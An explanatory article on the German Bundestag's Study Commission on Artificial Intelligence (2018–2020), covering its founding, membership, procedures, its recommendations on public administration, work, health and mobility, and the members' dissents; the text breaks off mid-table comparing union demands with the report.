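# The German Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2020) and its final report

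## What was the commission, who sat on it and how did it work?

The Study Commission "Artificial Intelligence – Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential" was a temporary advisory body of the Bundestag, the German parliament. Nineteen members of parliament and nineteen outside experts sat on it. They first met in September 2018, and the Bundestag published their final report on 28 October 2020 as printed paper 19/23700. Their task was to work out how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect the economy, the state and society, and to advise lawmakers on how to respond.

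### The instrument

The Bundestag uses study commissions (Enquete-Kommissionen) for questions that span several of its ordinary committees. Under section 56 of its rules of procedure, it can set one up to prepare decisions on large and important matters, and must do so if a quarter of its members request it. The main difference from an ordinary committee is that outside experts sit on it as full members. They help draft the report, vote on it and can add a dissenting opinion.

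A study commission produces a report but has little formal power. It cannot make law or bind the government, and unlike a parliamentary committee of inquiry, it cannot compel witnesses to appear. Section 56 requires the commission to submit its report early enough for the plenary to debate it before the electoral term ends. If the members cannot finish in time, they submit an interim report, and the Bundestag then decides whether the work should continue. After the debate, the ministries and parliamentary groups decide whether to take any further steps. The AI commission's report came out about a year before the term ended in autumn 2021, which left time for a debate but little for legislation.

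### Founding and mandate

The plan for the commission came from the governing coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD). In May 2018 they agreed to table a motion in June and seek a vote before the summer recess (CSU-Landesgruppe, 2018). Their working title mentioned only "social responsibility and economic potential". The motion that reached the plenary, printed paper 19/2978, added "social and ecological" potential to the title, and two opposition groups, the liberal FDP and the Left, had also signed it. Anna Christmann of the Greens attributed the broader brief to good talks between the groups.

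The Bundestag voted to set up the commission on Thursday 28 June 2018, as its plenary record shows. The English summary of the final report (Bundestag, 2020) gives 26 June, which is almost certainly the date of the motion. The paper with the next number, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), is a motion by the same four groups for a commission on vocational training and is dated 26 June. All groups voted in favour, including the Greens and the right-wing AfD, neither of which had signed the motion. Marc Jongen of the AfD complained that nobody had asked his group to sign; Tankred Schipanski of the CDU replied that all the groups had received the offer.

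The commission had a wide mandate. It first had to reach a common understanding of the technology and examine its present and future effects. It then had to draw up "concrete proposals" for political decision-makers and identify the need for state action at national, European and international level. *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, a set of written questions to the government by Christmann, Gehring and colleagues from March 2020, quotes the clauses on these last two tasks.

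In the founding debate, Sören Bartol of the SPD asked which decisions people should leave to machines. His colleague Daniela Kolbe spoke about autonomous weapons, robots in nursing care and software in Pennsylvania that helps judges decide on early release. Some speakers doubted that the commission would achieve much. Martin Hebner of the AfD, who had worked on AI projects in a financial company, called it "occupational therapy" because firms were already using the technology. Petra Sitte of the Left feared that its results might go unused, and the unaffiliated member Mario Mieruch recalled that experts from an earlier commission on the internet still complained of being ignored. René Röspel of the SPD, who would later chair one of the project groups, thought two years too short to settle what standing society should give people in relation to AI.

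### The members

The 19 parliamentary seats reflected the size of the groups: seven for the CDU/CSU, four for the SPD, and two each for the AfD, the FDP, the Left and the Greens. Kolbe chaired the commission. In the debate she had said she liked study commissions because their members look for consensus across party lines and work from evidence, both of which she often missed in current politics.

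Each group also nominated experts, in the same proportions. The SPD group's four were Sami Haddadin, a robotics researcher at the Technical University of Munich; Lothar Schröder, a member of the federal board of the service-sector union ver.di; Lena-Sophie Müller of D21, a network for the digital society; and Jan Kuhlen, a lawyer from D64, an association concerned with digital policy. The CDU/CSU nominated most of the experts from industry, including Susanne Dehmel of the digital industry association Bitkom and Sebastian Wieczorek of the software company SAP. The FDP nominated Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

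The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* lists, among others, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig and Stefan Heumann of the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung for the Left and the Greens. Zweig was already a public critic of automated scoring. The issue of the Bundestag's weekly paper, Das Parlament, that reported the vote to set up the commission on its front page (*Wenn Maschinen denken*) also carried an article in which she objected to credit scores that a bank clerk can pass on to a customer but cannot explain.

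The experts were formally independent of the parties that had picked them, and Burchardt stressed that he belonged to no party and answered only to himself. In practice, many of them sided with the group that had nominated them. For instance, the CDU/CSU's dissenting opinion on the data chapter of the summary bears the names of six experts alongside those of members of parliament. The expert half of the commission was therefore not a neutral panel, though this does not prove that the groups gave instructions, since a group will naturally choose people who already think as it does.

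### From the first session to the report

The commission held its first session on 27 September 2018, with the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, present (Röspel 2018, *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*). The session consisted mostly of 38 people introducing themselves. Burchardt described the planned routine at a conference the next day, in a discussion later printed (Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich 2019, *Künstliche Intelligenz*). One spokesperson from each parliamentary group would meet to set the rough direction, and then the full commission would convene. Smaller groups would handle the detail, but whether to divide them by ministry, technology or area of use was still undecided.

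The members chose areas in which AI is used and formed six project groups. The first three worked from February to September 2019, and the other three started in October 2019.

| Project group | Phase | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Business | First | Start-ups, small and medium-sized firms and corporations; industry, commerce, finance and agriculture; a common goal for 2030 |
| 2. Government | First | Public administration; smart cities and open data; public safety, national security and IT security |
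| 3. Health | First | Diagnosis, therapy and nursing; availability of data; liability and approval |
| 4. Work, education and research | Second | Effects on jobs and working conditions; AI in schools and universities; research fields |
| 5. Mobility | Second | Road, rail, air and water transport; competition; urban development |
| 6. Media | Second | Deep fakes, recommendation systems, social bots, political microtargeting and the regulation of platforms |

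Each group took stock of its field, discussed the problems it expected and drew up recommendations. Several also used a SWOT analysis, a standard business exercise that lists strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Outside guests spoke to both the project groups and the full commission.

The summaries of the first three groups' preliminary results, published on 18 December 2019, were already negotiated texts. In a footnote to the business group's summary, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), a minority objects that only AI that serves the common good deserves public support, not AI as such. Christmann and her colleagues wanted the government to act on these first recommendations immediately rather than wait for the final report.

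When the pandemic came in the second phase, the project groups moved to video conferences and digital platforms, and the full commission met online or in hybrid form. The commission also studied Covid-19 and gave it a separate chapter. It still kept to its timetable. The magazine Digitale Welt (2018) had reported that proposals were due after the summer recess of 2020, and the members presented their findings on 28 September 2020. The report was published a month later. Schröder and Röspel (2020), who compiled passages for trade union readers, count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups in all.

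The commission divided its groups by area of use, so topics such as data, law and ethics came up in every group. The members identified these common themes only after the groups had discussed their own fields, and then pooled them in the general report (Mantelbericht), which was placed at the front.

The published volume has three parts. Chapter A is a summary, and chapter B explains the brief and the working methods. Chapter C, which makes up nearly all of the roughly 800 pages, contains the general report followed by the reports of the six project groups. The general report covers data, discrimination and risk, law, ethics, society, ecological sustainability, research and pandemics. Members also added 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them.

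The commission's members thought "AI" an awkward and emotionally charged term, and they deliberately clarified it without defining it. They concentrated on learning systems, meaning software whose behaviour people set by training it on data, and the report uses "AI system" in that sense. They also limited themselves to "weak" AI that was already in use or looked realistic within the next few years, so the recommendations address the systems of 2020 and their near successors. The members wrote that no existing system came close to human abilities, and they considered such a development very unlikely in the short or medium term.

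### How open was the work?

The founding debate ended in a contested vote on only one point, public access. The Greens agreed to the commission but tabled an amendment (printed paper 19/3016) to open all its meetings to the public. Christmann argued that people will accept a new technology only if they trust it, so it was wrong for the commission to meet behind closed doors. Her colleague Dieter Janecek pointed to France, where the government had held more than 200 local events on AI. The Left, the AfD and one FDP member supported the amendment. The CDU/CSU and the SPD voted it down, according to Das Parlament.

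The argument continued in the first session. Burchardt said that he often agreed with the Greens, but he defended closed meetings. He argued that politicians must be able to admit what they do not know, and that scientists must be able to speak without their employers watching on television. He suggested opening sessions at regular intervals and holding the others in private. He also remarked that outsiders do not sit in when Coca-Cola plans its marketing, and the moderator, the computer scientist Constanze Kurz, challenged the comparison. A parliament does owe the public more than a soft drinks company does. His point about speaking freely is harder to dismiss, because people in a body that is supposed to reach consensus need to be able to change their minds.

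The public eventually got access to much of the material and some of the events. Parliamentary television broadcast the first session. The Bundestag put all the experts' presentations from commission meetings online, along with the project groups' summaries. In spring 2020 the commission opened a digital platform where citizens could discuss AI with each other and with the members. When the members presented their findings in September 2020, livestream viewers could ask them questions.

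But direct participation came late. The first three project groups had already published their preliminary results when the platform opened, so citizens' comments were most likely to influence the other three groups and the general report. Because of the pandemic, the commission then could no longer hold focus groups (guided discussions with members of the public), and it cancelled a delegation trip to Russia and Finland. Finland would have been instructive on engaging the public, because Janecek had praised a 30-hour online course from Helsinki that the country was using to try to familiarise its population with AI.

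### Why so many advisory bodies?

The federal government and the European Commission were also developing AI policy while the study commission worked. The federal government adopted its own AI strategy in November 2018, less than two months after the constituting session. It had also appointed the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that reported in October 2019 and proposed risk classes for algorithmic systems. A Digital Council advised the chancellor. A High-Level Expert Group on AI worked for the European Commission, whose White Paper, *Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2020), set out options for European policy on 19 February 2020.

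The explanation is partly constitutional. Kurz, who had sat on an earlier study commission, pointed out that the Digital Council and the Data Ethics Commission belonged to the government, whereas a study commission advises only the Bundestag. Parliament has to scrutinise the government's AI policy, so it has good reason to want advice that the government did not commission.

The bodies also had different jobs. In the founding debate, Bartol asked why the Bundestag should set up a commission when the government was going to present the outline of its strategy in three weeks, and answered that Germany needed a debate across the whole of society. Kurz's reading of the outline lends him some support. She said that the research and economics ministries had written it, and that it dealt mainly with funding and left out the discrimination and hidden decisions that worried newspaper readers. Schipanski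 saw no harm in the overlap, because the commission could take up the results of the government's work as they came in.

The overlap still caused problems. The commission started too late to influence the first version of the strategy and could only hope to affect the revision planned for 2020. Christmann had warned from the start that the government must not use the commission as an excuse to postpone projects it had already announced, such as the AI centre with France. By March 2020, advice was arriving from the EU expert group, the White Paper, the national strategy and the first three project groups, and Christmann and colleagues asked the government how it intended to bring the recommendations together.

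## What did the final report recommend for the state, work, health and mobility?

The commission's recommendations depend heavily on how its members understood learning systems. In passages of the general report that Schröder and Röspel reproduce, the members described AI systems as intelligent systems that people design from hardware, software or both to solve complex problems. Such a system collects and analyses data, then responds in a way that suits the task. The designers of a learning system provide only its starting configuration. Further training can change how it works, and people often find its behaviour hard to follow. An office or hospital that uses one may therefore be unable to explain a particular result, and the system may change after someone has approved it. Much of the commission's advice tries to address these two difficulties.

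The members warned readers not to expect from a machine's "learning" or "judging" what they would expect from a person's, and they wrote that only a human can bear responsibility. In chapter 1.4 they forecast that systems close to human abilities were very unlikely in the short or medium term, which now looks mistaken. By late 2026 AI systems had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and they often completed programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The members noted that scientists disagreed about how close AI could come to human abilities, but in most of their recommendations they assumed a tool with one job, such as reading scans or sorting job applications.

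### The state

The commission's members concluded that an authority may not use a system to decide claims that the law leaves to officials' discretion, such as those for a welfare hardship grant, as long as the system remains a black box to outsiders. Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, guarantees that people can challenge any act of the state in court, and a court that reviews a discretionary decision has to know which considerations led to it. Older expert systems, in which programmers write out the rules, can supply these considerations, but neural networks could not.

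The office could therefore fully automate a decision only where a statute expressly allows it and the law fixes the outcome. Lawyers call decisions with a fixed outcome "bound" and usually recognise them by wording such as "must" or "is to". A flat payment to everyone above a certain age would be an example, because an official who has checked the date of birth has no discretion. Three provisions set the limits on full automation, one each in the tax code, the social code and the law on administrative procedure.

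The members added that learning systems could not give such insight "so far", which leaves open the possibility that better technology might. A system that disclosed the real grounds for its decisions would meet their test, but a plausible justification generated afterwards would not be enough, since the court needs to know the considerations that actually produced the decision.

The office could instead keep its officials and show them the system's recommendation on each claim. No statute covered this case in 2020. Under a constitutional principle that the members derived from Article 20(3), whether it needs one depends on whether the use of AI is itself a burden on the claimant. If officials overrule the system freely, its recommendation is only one of the things they consider, but if they nearly always follow it, the recommendation is in effect the decision, and parliament may have to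 authorise its use by law. Nobody knew how officials behave in practice, so the members left the question open. The government group asked for studies of the sociological and psychological effects of AI advice, including whether staff contradict it in their everyday work and so prevent mistakes.

This is sound legal reasoning, but it gave authorities little guidance. They could introduce advisory systems before anyone had settled whether doing so required a law. The members also said that a burden becomes more likely the more often officials follow a system's advice, but they named no point at which a statute becomes necessary. The government group's own text is not entirely consistent either. On page 201 of the report, the group rules out learning systems wherever an authority has discretion or must explain its decision, yet two pages later it expects AI recommendations to relieve officials,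 depending on how much latitude the rules leave them. The statement on page 201 probably refers to full automation.

The government group's other recommendations concern how authorities buy and run AI. Before introducing a system, an authority should define the system's purpose, quality targets and measure of fairness, and assess the likely consequences. It should then keep evaluating the system and be prepared to redesign it or stop using it. Transparency duties would depend on the system's risk class. Officials who use software to make potentially harmful decisions would learn how machine learning works and why its results are statistical. The group also wanted citizens' groups, welfare organisations and disability associations to take part early, when an authority sets the criteria and selects the data.

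The final report recommended that authorities regularly check both the machine's result and the final human decision for discrimination where fundamental rights are at stake, for instance in access to social benefits. Checking both is sensible because an official might correct a biased recommendation or follow a fair one selectively, and testing the software alone would miss this.

### Work

Few German companies used AI during the commission's work. The business group cited a study by the economics ministry in which 5 percent of companies said they used AI technologies themselves and 75 percent said AI was not relevant to them. The German Bundestag's *PG 4 Projektgruppenbericht*, the September 2020 summary from the group on work, education and research, puts the share using AI at 6 percent for 2020, with another 22 percent testing AI or planning to. Both figures predate ChatGPT and do not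 indicate present use.

With so few companies to study, the group had little evidence on what AI would do to jobs. It noted that earlier waves of automation had not caused large net losses, because new jobs had always outnumbered the jobs lost. But it doubted that this pattern would hold, since AI might affect cognitive work, which had so far been relatively hard to automate. Germany might then have sudden job losses and a shortage of skilled workers at the same time.

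The group therefore recommended that trade associations, unions and research institutes work together to monitor developments closely in each sector. Special funding programmes would add to the work of the AI Observatory, which the labour ministry had set up to spot the effects of AI early. The group also asked for long-term research inside companies, because there were too few studies of how firms use AI for the group to derive general advice from practice.

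Its most detailed proposals concern co-determination. An earlier study commission, on the internet and digital society, had warned in 2013 that digitisation was weakening employees' established rights over the technical monitoring of their performance and behaviour. With learning systems, a works council may also agree to a system that later behaves differently. The group wanted co-determination to cover a system's whole life, from when the employer defines its goals, through configuration and operation, to evaluation and further development.

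Works councils would also gain influence over the amount and intensity of work that results when people work with machines. They would have easy access to outside experts, paid for by the employer or the public, and the group suggested examining whether the state should expand its technology advice centres. The most concrete recommendation would give employees' representatives the right to initiate and co-decide training measures. Most of the others are aims that lawmakers would have had to turn into amendments.

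The group was stricter on personnel matters, recommending that humans continue to make the decisions. Employers should not feed AI systems data that the people concerned cannot deliberately control, which seems to cover such things as involuntary facial expressions. They should tell applicants and staff that they use AI, for what purpose and by what logic. Providers and users of recruitment software would have to ensure that the data are good and that the system does not discriminate.

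The Bundestag's English summary uses the phrase "decent work by design" for several aims. Machines should take over monotonous and dangerous tasks first. Employees should still be able to deal with other people at work, get feedback from humans and see themselves as part of a workforce. To put this into practice, the project group proposed standards, audits and certificates from neutral third parties, so that a works council could judge a product without examining the software.

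The project group only had time to begin discussing social security. The members recommended that the next Bundestag set up an expert commission to examine, among other things, whether, and by what criteria, vulnerable workers at platform companies need social insurance. The group also wanted computer science to become a compulsory school subject and proposed a public learning platform where anyone could find and book courses on AI.

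Lothar Schröder, the trade unionist among the experts, later compared the report with 21 union demands. He found full agreement on 15, partial agreement on four and none on two, which were state-funded part-time training and protection for whistleblowers. His assessment was generous. For example, he counted the demand that AI must create more jobs than it destroys as met, although no report can ensure that.

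### Health

The health group, which Anna Christmann chaired, condensed its advice into ten recommendations. The German Bundestag's *PG 3 Projektgruppenbericht*, the group's summary of December 2019, already contains them, and the final report repeats them almost word for word. In short, they are:

1. Draw up a strategy for AI in health within a year, with funded steps for the next five years.
2. Speed up digitisation and raise spending on IT to the international level.
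3. Make more health data available for research.
4. Teach AI skills in all health professions.
5. Build interdisciplinary research networks and fund long-term flagship projects.
6. Open existing funding to start-ups or create new funding for them.
7. Adapt approval procedures and consider temporary reimbursement for technologies on trial.
8. Identify gaps in liability and close them where necessary.
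9. Design applications around the needs of patients, people in care and nursing staff.
10. Give all patients access to AI and let them decide against it.

One basic obstacle to AI in health care was that many medical institutions did not hold their data in digital form, so nobody could train a system on it. German hospitals spent about 1.5 to 1.7 percent of their budgets on IT, compared with about 4 percent in the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland. German hospitals spent 105.7 billion euros in total in 2017, so reaching 4 percent would have cost roughly 2.5 billion euros more a year. The group wanted the federal government and the states to share the effort.

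The group proposed that patients could voluntarily release their records for research, decide how much to release, and withdraw their consent later. Decentralised trust centres would first anonymise or pseudonymise the records. A national care register, or a network of registers, would then manage them and give researchers access under strict security rules. This requires hospitals and laboratories to record data in compatible formats, so the group also asked for a strategy on common standards.

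Anonymising data removes the link to the patient, which works for some uses, such as diagnosis from images. It is much less reliable for genetic data or for many combined records, because someone may still be able to identify the patient. Pseudonymisation replaces the name with a code, so doctors can tell a patient if researchers discover something important, and the group thought patients might prefer it for that reason. Withdrawing consent also seems to depend on such a link, since nobody can remove a record they can no longer find. The members also noted that people who release their genetic data reveal something about their relatives.

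The law also hindered researchers, who had to deal with 16 state data protection laws, 16 state hospital laws and further federal rules. The group called for a joint federal-state working group to harmonise them as quickly as possible.

Approval was difficult because regulators normally assess a finished product, and a learning system may change afterwards. The group asked the federal government to press for European rules that let these systems keep developing in a way that benefits patients. In the meantime, the federal institute that oversees medical devices would advise developers, especially start-ups. Even an approved product may fail if the statutory health insurers do not pay for it. Germany had already provided for a trial phase for health apps, and the group wanted the government to consider temporary reimbursement for other new technologies while they were being tested.

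The tenth recommendation includes a right not to know. This right matters for some of the uses the group examined, such as software that detects early signs of Alzheimer's disease in a person's speech. Patients may not want an early diagnosis of an illness that doctors cannot cure, and the group asked doctors to be especially sensitive in such cases.

Patients may also refuse AI altogether, provided their refusal does not disadvantage other patients, now or in the future, or cause disproportionate extra costs that restrict the health system's solidarity principle. The right is therefore strongest while AI is new and optional. If software one day reads most scans at a fraction of the cost, a patient who insists on a human reading could well cause such extra costs.

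In nursing, the group did not want AI to replace staff. It gave examples such as an intelligent mattress that helps to position patients better, and hoped that such aids would give nurses more time for personal attention. It wanted decisions about whether a machine takes over a task to be based on quality of care, not cost pressure. The group also proposed changing the criteria for the official list of nursing aids to include benefits such as greater independence.

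### Mobility

Daniela Kluckert of the FDP chaired the mobility group. In the group's own account, the German Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), a majority complains that planners and funding bodies often look at each means of transport in isolation. The group wanted them to plan for the whole system, and asked for faster expansion of mobile networks and standardised data exchange between operators.

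For roads, the group concentrated on automated and connected driving. It saw the greatest need for action in research and funding, where it wanted industry, research institutes and public authorities to work together more closely and the ministries to coordinate their programmes. It was particularly interested in the countryside, where buses are infrequent. It recommended turning pilot projects with self-driving public transport into regular services, for example on fixed routes between transport hubs, and said tax incentives could make private car sharing more attractive. It also advised lawmakers to check which existing liability rules cover automated driving before writing new ones.

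The main problem on the railways was an overloaded network. Because the state owns the railway company Deutsche Bahn, the group recommended that the government and parliament use their influence to oblige the company to introduce already available AI as soon as possible, and to set milestones for later uses. This was one of the group's most direct proposals, since the federal government could act on it without waiting for Europe or private firms.

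In aviation, by contrast, many of the gains depend on other countries. AI can route aircraft more efficiently only if European states manage their airspace jointly, so the group called for progress on the Single European Sky, the EU's long-running plan to do this. It also wanted worldwide technical standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization. Autonomous flight had met with little acceptance, and the group considered a broad public debate and high ethical standards essential. Shipping was at an earlier stage, and the group proposed further developing the digital systems that sea and inland ports already used for logistics, along with more research on environmentally friendly supply chains.

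For all four areas, the group recommended test sites and real-world laboratories, ideally linked across Europe, to bring new technology into regular service faster and build public trust in it. Its advice on certification is less convincing. To avoid slowing development, the group wanted certification to start with the existing standards for systems without AI, adding new ones only if necessary. Yet it also called for a research programme on how to verify and validate AI systems, because hardly anyone had worked on the subject. If engineers do not yet know how to show that a learning system is safe, a standard written for conventional software may miss important faults. In a closing note, the group admitted that the pandemic had made some of its traffic forecasts outdated, and it advised setting new priorities once better studies were available.

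### Business, research, media and sustainability

The business group wanted German firms to turn research into products more quickly. According to the group's summary, the German Bundestag's *PG 1 Projektgruppenbericht*, its central proposal for this was the regulatory sandbox, a place such as a particular hospital or motorway where researchers can run real experiments under lighter rules. The group also suggested a standard national contract to settle patent rights between universities and companies. It called for publicly funded "moonshot" projects that benefit society, and the final report gives smooth simultaneous translation and longer, healthier lives through targeted diagnosis and therapy as possible examples. The commission wanted Germany and other European states to invest far more in research and to give basic AI research a permanent place in universities. For the media, it proposed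 legal limits on the personal data that parties and platforms may use to target political advertising, and opposed the uncontrolled use of upload filters where a judgement depends on context. The members recommended a "Sustainable AI" brand for applications that use energy and resources efficiently, and a study of how much carbon dioxide AI could save in energy, industry, agriculture, housing and transport. They also cited an estimate that a single training run of a very large neural network could cause more than 300 tonnes of emissions. The brand would need measurable criteria to be more than a marketing label, and the business group supported it only if someone could define and enforce them.

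## Where did the members disagree, and how was the report received?

A majority supported the recommendations, but many members objected to particular passages. They added 71 dissenting opinions to the report, which runs to about 800 pages, and other members answered with six printed replies. A dissenting opinion allowed members to reject a passage and still vote for the report as a whole. Nearly all the parliamentary groups voted for it, and only the Left abstained, according to Hoffmann's *Nicht besonders clever* (2020), an article in the weekly Jungle World.

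Three of the dissents concern chapters of the English summary. The CDU/CSU submitted two, on data and on "People and Society", and the Left submitted one on business and work. The AfD, the FDP and the Greens submitted none on the summary. The Bundestag's footnotes list who signed each dissent but not their arguments, although the chapters it covers usually indicate which passage they objected to.

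The CDU/CSU, the largest governing group, had to dissent because the other members of the commission could outvote it. Together with the experts it had nominated, it held 14 of the 38 seats. In the plenary, it had a majority with the SPD.

### Risk classes and liability

The members could not agree on whether to sort all AI systems into risk classes in advance. The idea came from the Data Ethics Commission, whose report the justice ministry presented on 23 October 2019. According to the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, that commission wanted to grade algorithms on five levels of "criticality", based on how much harm they could do. Systems on the lowest level would need no special rules. At higher levels, operators would face duties such as disclosure and then advance approval, and the state would completely or partly ban applications on the fifth level.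 The industry association Bitkom (2019) said on the day of the report's presentation that the proposals for algorithms went too far.

The study commission took up the proposal quickly. On 4 November 2019 it heard the Data Ethics Commission's two spokeswomen in public, with 20 minutes scheduled for them (Bundestag, 2019). It returned to the subject on 10 February 2020, with about two hours scheduled for public discussion of classification, bias, risk classes and the control of algorithms (Bundestag, 2020). Katharina Zweig gave one of the opening talks.

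In the summary, the members call a general classification in advance "controversial" without elaborating. Their recommendations in the general report, which Schröder and Röspel reproduce, suggest what the opponents feared. The members warned against placing AI systems under blanket suspicion and wanted requirements only for high-risk applications. They also wanted any demand for transparency to depend on how critical the system is in its particular use.

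This objection has some force. The same image-recognition software might sort holiday photos or help a doctor look for tumours, so its risk depends on the use, and a developer may not know every use in advance. Classifying everything would also mean paperwork for many harmless products. But someone still has to decide which applications are high-risk, which means classifying them into two levels instead of five, so the members had only reduced the problem.

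The members wanted lawmakers to review the existing rules in each sector and add requirements where a particular use of AI creates additional risks. The authorities that already supervise a sector would usually enforce these rules, since they know the field. This makes sense for medical devices and vehicles, which already need approval. It is less clear who would supervise recruitment software, because employers in every sector can use it. The members also wanted Germany to help develop the European Commission's White Paper into a uniform EU strategy, with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments.

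The SPD wanted to go further and had called for an "algorithm TÜV", named after the German organisations that inspect cars, to check for discrimination in software that assesses borrowers or job applicants. According to Hoffmann, the members could not agree on this. The recommendations on certification include parts of the idea, but not an inspection body to carry them out.

On liability, the members considered existing law fundamentally suited to compensating people for damage from AI systems and saw no urgent need for new provisions. They added that technical standards should make AI systems' internal processes traceable, so that people can prove what happened. This matters because an injured person often has to show what went wrong, which is very difficult when no one can see how the system works. If engineers cannot make learning systems traceable, the argument for leaving liability law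 alone is much weaker.

The project group on government was stricter about the state's own systems. Authorities would have to classify the risk of every system that relies on a statistical model learned from data. If a system's mistakes could cause more than trivial harm, the authority would also have to disclose the data behind it, the type and quality of the input, and the quality criteria. The group justified this by arguing that the state's sovereign powers carry a special duty of care.

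People can often avoid a company but not a public authority, which is a good reason to treat the state differently. But this has some odd results. A town hall would have to classify a learning program that sorts its post, while a company next door could use the same program without classifying it.

### Data protection

The majority wanted to preserve the balance between data protection and innovation in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. They accepted that it was sometimes unclear how the rules apply to AI. Codes of conduct and certification, which the GDPR already provides for, would clarify some of these points. After an evaluation in five years, lawmakers could replace the voluntary commitments with legislation if necessary, but the GDPR's fundamental principles would not change. The members also suggested examining whether deliberately re-identifying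 people in anonymised data should become a criminal offence.

Eight CDU/CSU politicians and six experts signed a dissenting statement on the summary's data chapter and the recommendations in the general report's chapter on law. The CDU/CSU group had only seven seats, so one of the eight politicians was presumably a substitute. The passage on data protection is the only part of the data chapter that comes from those recommendations, so it was almost certainly the one they objected to.

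One of the six experts was Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management. In its reaction to the final report, Bitkom (2020) demanded that data availability and data sovereignty replace data minimisation as the guiding principle, arguing that data are too valuable to leave permanently unused. Data minimisation means that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and it is one of the fundamental principles that the majority wanted to leave unchanged. Bitkom's demand shows how far apart the two sides could be, though the other signatories may have had different reasons for signing.

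The case for changing this is that learning systems often improve with more data, and developers may discover a useful purpose for the data only after collecting it. A code of conduct cannot solve that problem if the principle itself is the obstacle. Companies elsewhere may also face fewer restrictions, which would put German firms at a disadvantage from the start.

The majority could reply that people will not hand over their data to companies they distrust. The business group found that people in Germany were still ambivalent about accepting AI, and listed data protection among the aspects that mattered. Data minimisation also allows a large data set if the purpose requires one. A hospital that needs 100,000 scans to train a diagnostic system does not breach the principle just by using that many, though it still needs a legal basis.

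The GDPR was also only one cause of the shortage of data. In the general report, the members explained that large companies' data collections make it difficult or even impossible for competitors with little data to challenge them. Smaller companies could pool their data, but such plans often fail because pooling might break competition law. Factory sensor readings usually contain no personal data, so a weaker GDPR would not make more of them available.

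The majority's argument seems stronger on the principle, but its five-year timetable is a weakness because that is a long wait for a start-up that wants to know whether its product is legal. The business group had discussed quicker remedies, namely uniform criteria for the data protection authorities and model documents for each industry.

### A tax on platforms

The members agreed that AI-based recommendation systems strengthen platforms in the media markets, even those that offer no content of their own. The summary therefore recommends a digital tax, alongside antitrust law, on the AI-based services of platforms and social networks. These services bring them a disproportionate share of advertising.

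The same eight CDU/CSU politicians dissented, this time with four experts. Their statement formally covers the whole chapter on people and society, including the advice on political advertising and upload filters. It also covers the media group's recommendations on media markets, so the tax was probably the target. Alexander Filipović and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, who had signed the data dissent, did not sign this one, so the experts did not always follow the politicians.

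Hoffmann criticised the members for not explaining what the tax would look like. The criticism is fair, because a tax needs a rate and a base, and a social network's income from AI would be hard to separate from its other income. The media group had conceded, in a passage Hoffmann quotes, that nobody could yet trace the economic effects on the media exactly to AI. A tax also would not produce more diverse media unless the revenue went to journalism or the platforms changed their behaviour.

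Other measures were less controversial. The media group agreed in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Medien“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020) that people need lasting help to improve their skills with digital news. The group also wanted people to be able to find content from publishers, public broadcasters and other quality media on every network.

### The Left's objections

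Petra Sitte, Jessica Tatti and the expert Florian Butollo signed the Left's dissent on business and work. Sitte gave separate reasons for abstaining in the final vote, and Hoffmann quotes them from a press release. She said the report lacked proposals for basing AI on a different European concept of social and democratic values. She also said it wrongly focused on Germany as a business location, defining the country's development only as competition with the United States and China.

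Sitte's "only" overstates the role of competition, though competition did play a large part in the members' thinking. The business group wrote that a pioneer in ethics is unlikely to succeed without technical ability, robust infrastructure and business models that can grow. But it also warned that promoting AI purely for economic motives would push the community's basic principles into second place. In its vision for 2030, AI has not made income and wealth in Germany more unequal, and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, has even fallen.

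That vision is an aspiration, however, and the summary's measures for business are more conventional. They include growth funds for start-ups, easier access to public contracts, and advice and data pools for medium-sized firms. None of these would necessarily make incomes more equal, which gives Sitte's complaint some support.

The members came closer to the Left's general concern on public funding. The general report calls for targeted public money for applications that could benefit society but struggle to establish themselves on the market. A minority in the business group had wanted to support only AI for the common good, but the members gave such AI priority without limiting funding to it.

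### Autonomous weapons

The government group agreed that the international community should outlaw or condemn lethal autonomous weapons, but its members disagreed on whether governments should negotiate towards a ban. The lack of a generally accepted international definition made the subject harder to discuss. Yet in the English summary, the members call on the federal government to work towards "a worldwide ban" in a way that allows as many states as possible to take part.

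Translation may explain some of this. The German verb for what the group agreed to do, *ächten*, can mean to ban something legally or to condemn it politically or morally. A member who opposed negotiating a ban could therefore still accept the agreed position.

Seeking to include as many states as possible also weakens the demand. States that are developing such weapons are probably the least willing to sign a treaty against them. A government may therefore have to choose between starting with a declaration or a set of rules to include these states and pursuing a strict ban with fewer states. The recommendation does not settle which Germany should prefer.

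### Trade unions and the SPD

Lothar Schröder published his scorecard of the union ver.di's demands in November 2020, together with the passages that he and René Röspel had selected. Fifteen of the scorecard's 21 traffic lights are green. The four yellow lights, for partial agreement, mark the demands for a fair distribution of work, stronger social insurance, a legal right to lifelong training and a special data protection law for employees.

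Some of the ratings fit the members' text better than others:

| ver.di's demand | Schröder's rating | What the members recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Always make the use of chatbots clear | Green | Simple labelling, with chatbots as an example |
| A binding check for dangers before any use of AI | Green | Risk classification for the state's learning systems; elsewhere, requirements only for high-risk uses |
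| A ban on autonomous weapons | Green | International condemnation, with a split over negotiating a ban |
| Stronger social insurance, with contributions from platform operators | Yellow | An expert commission to examine cover for vulnerable platform workers |
| A legal right to lifelong training | Yellow | Continuing training that is accessible to everyone |

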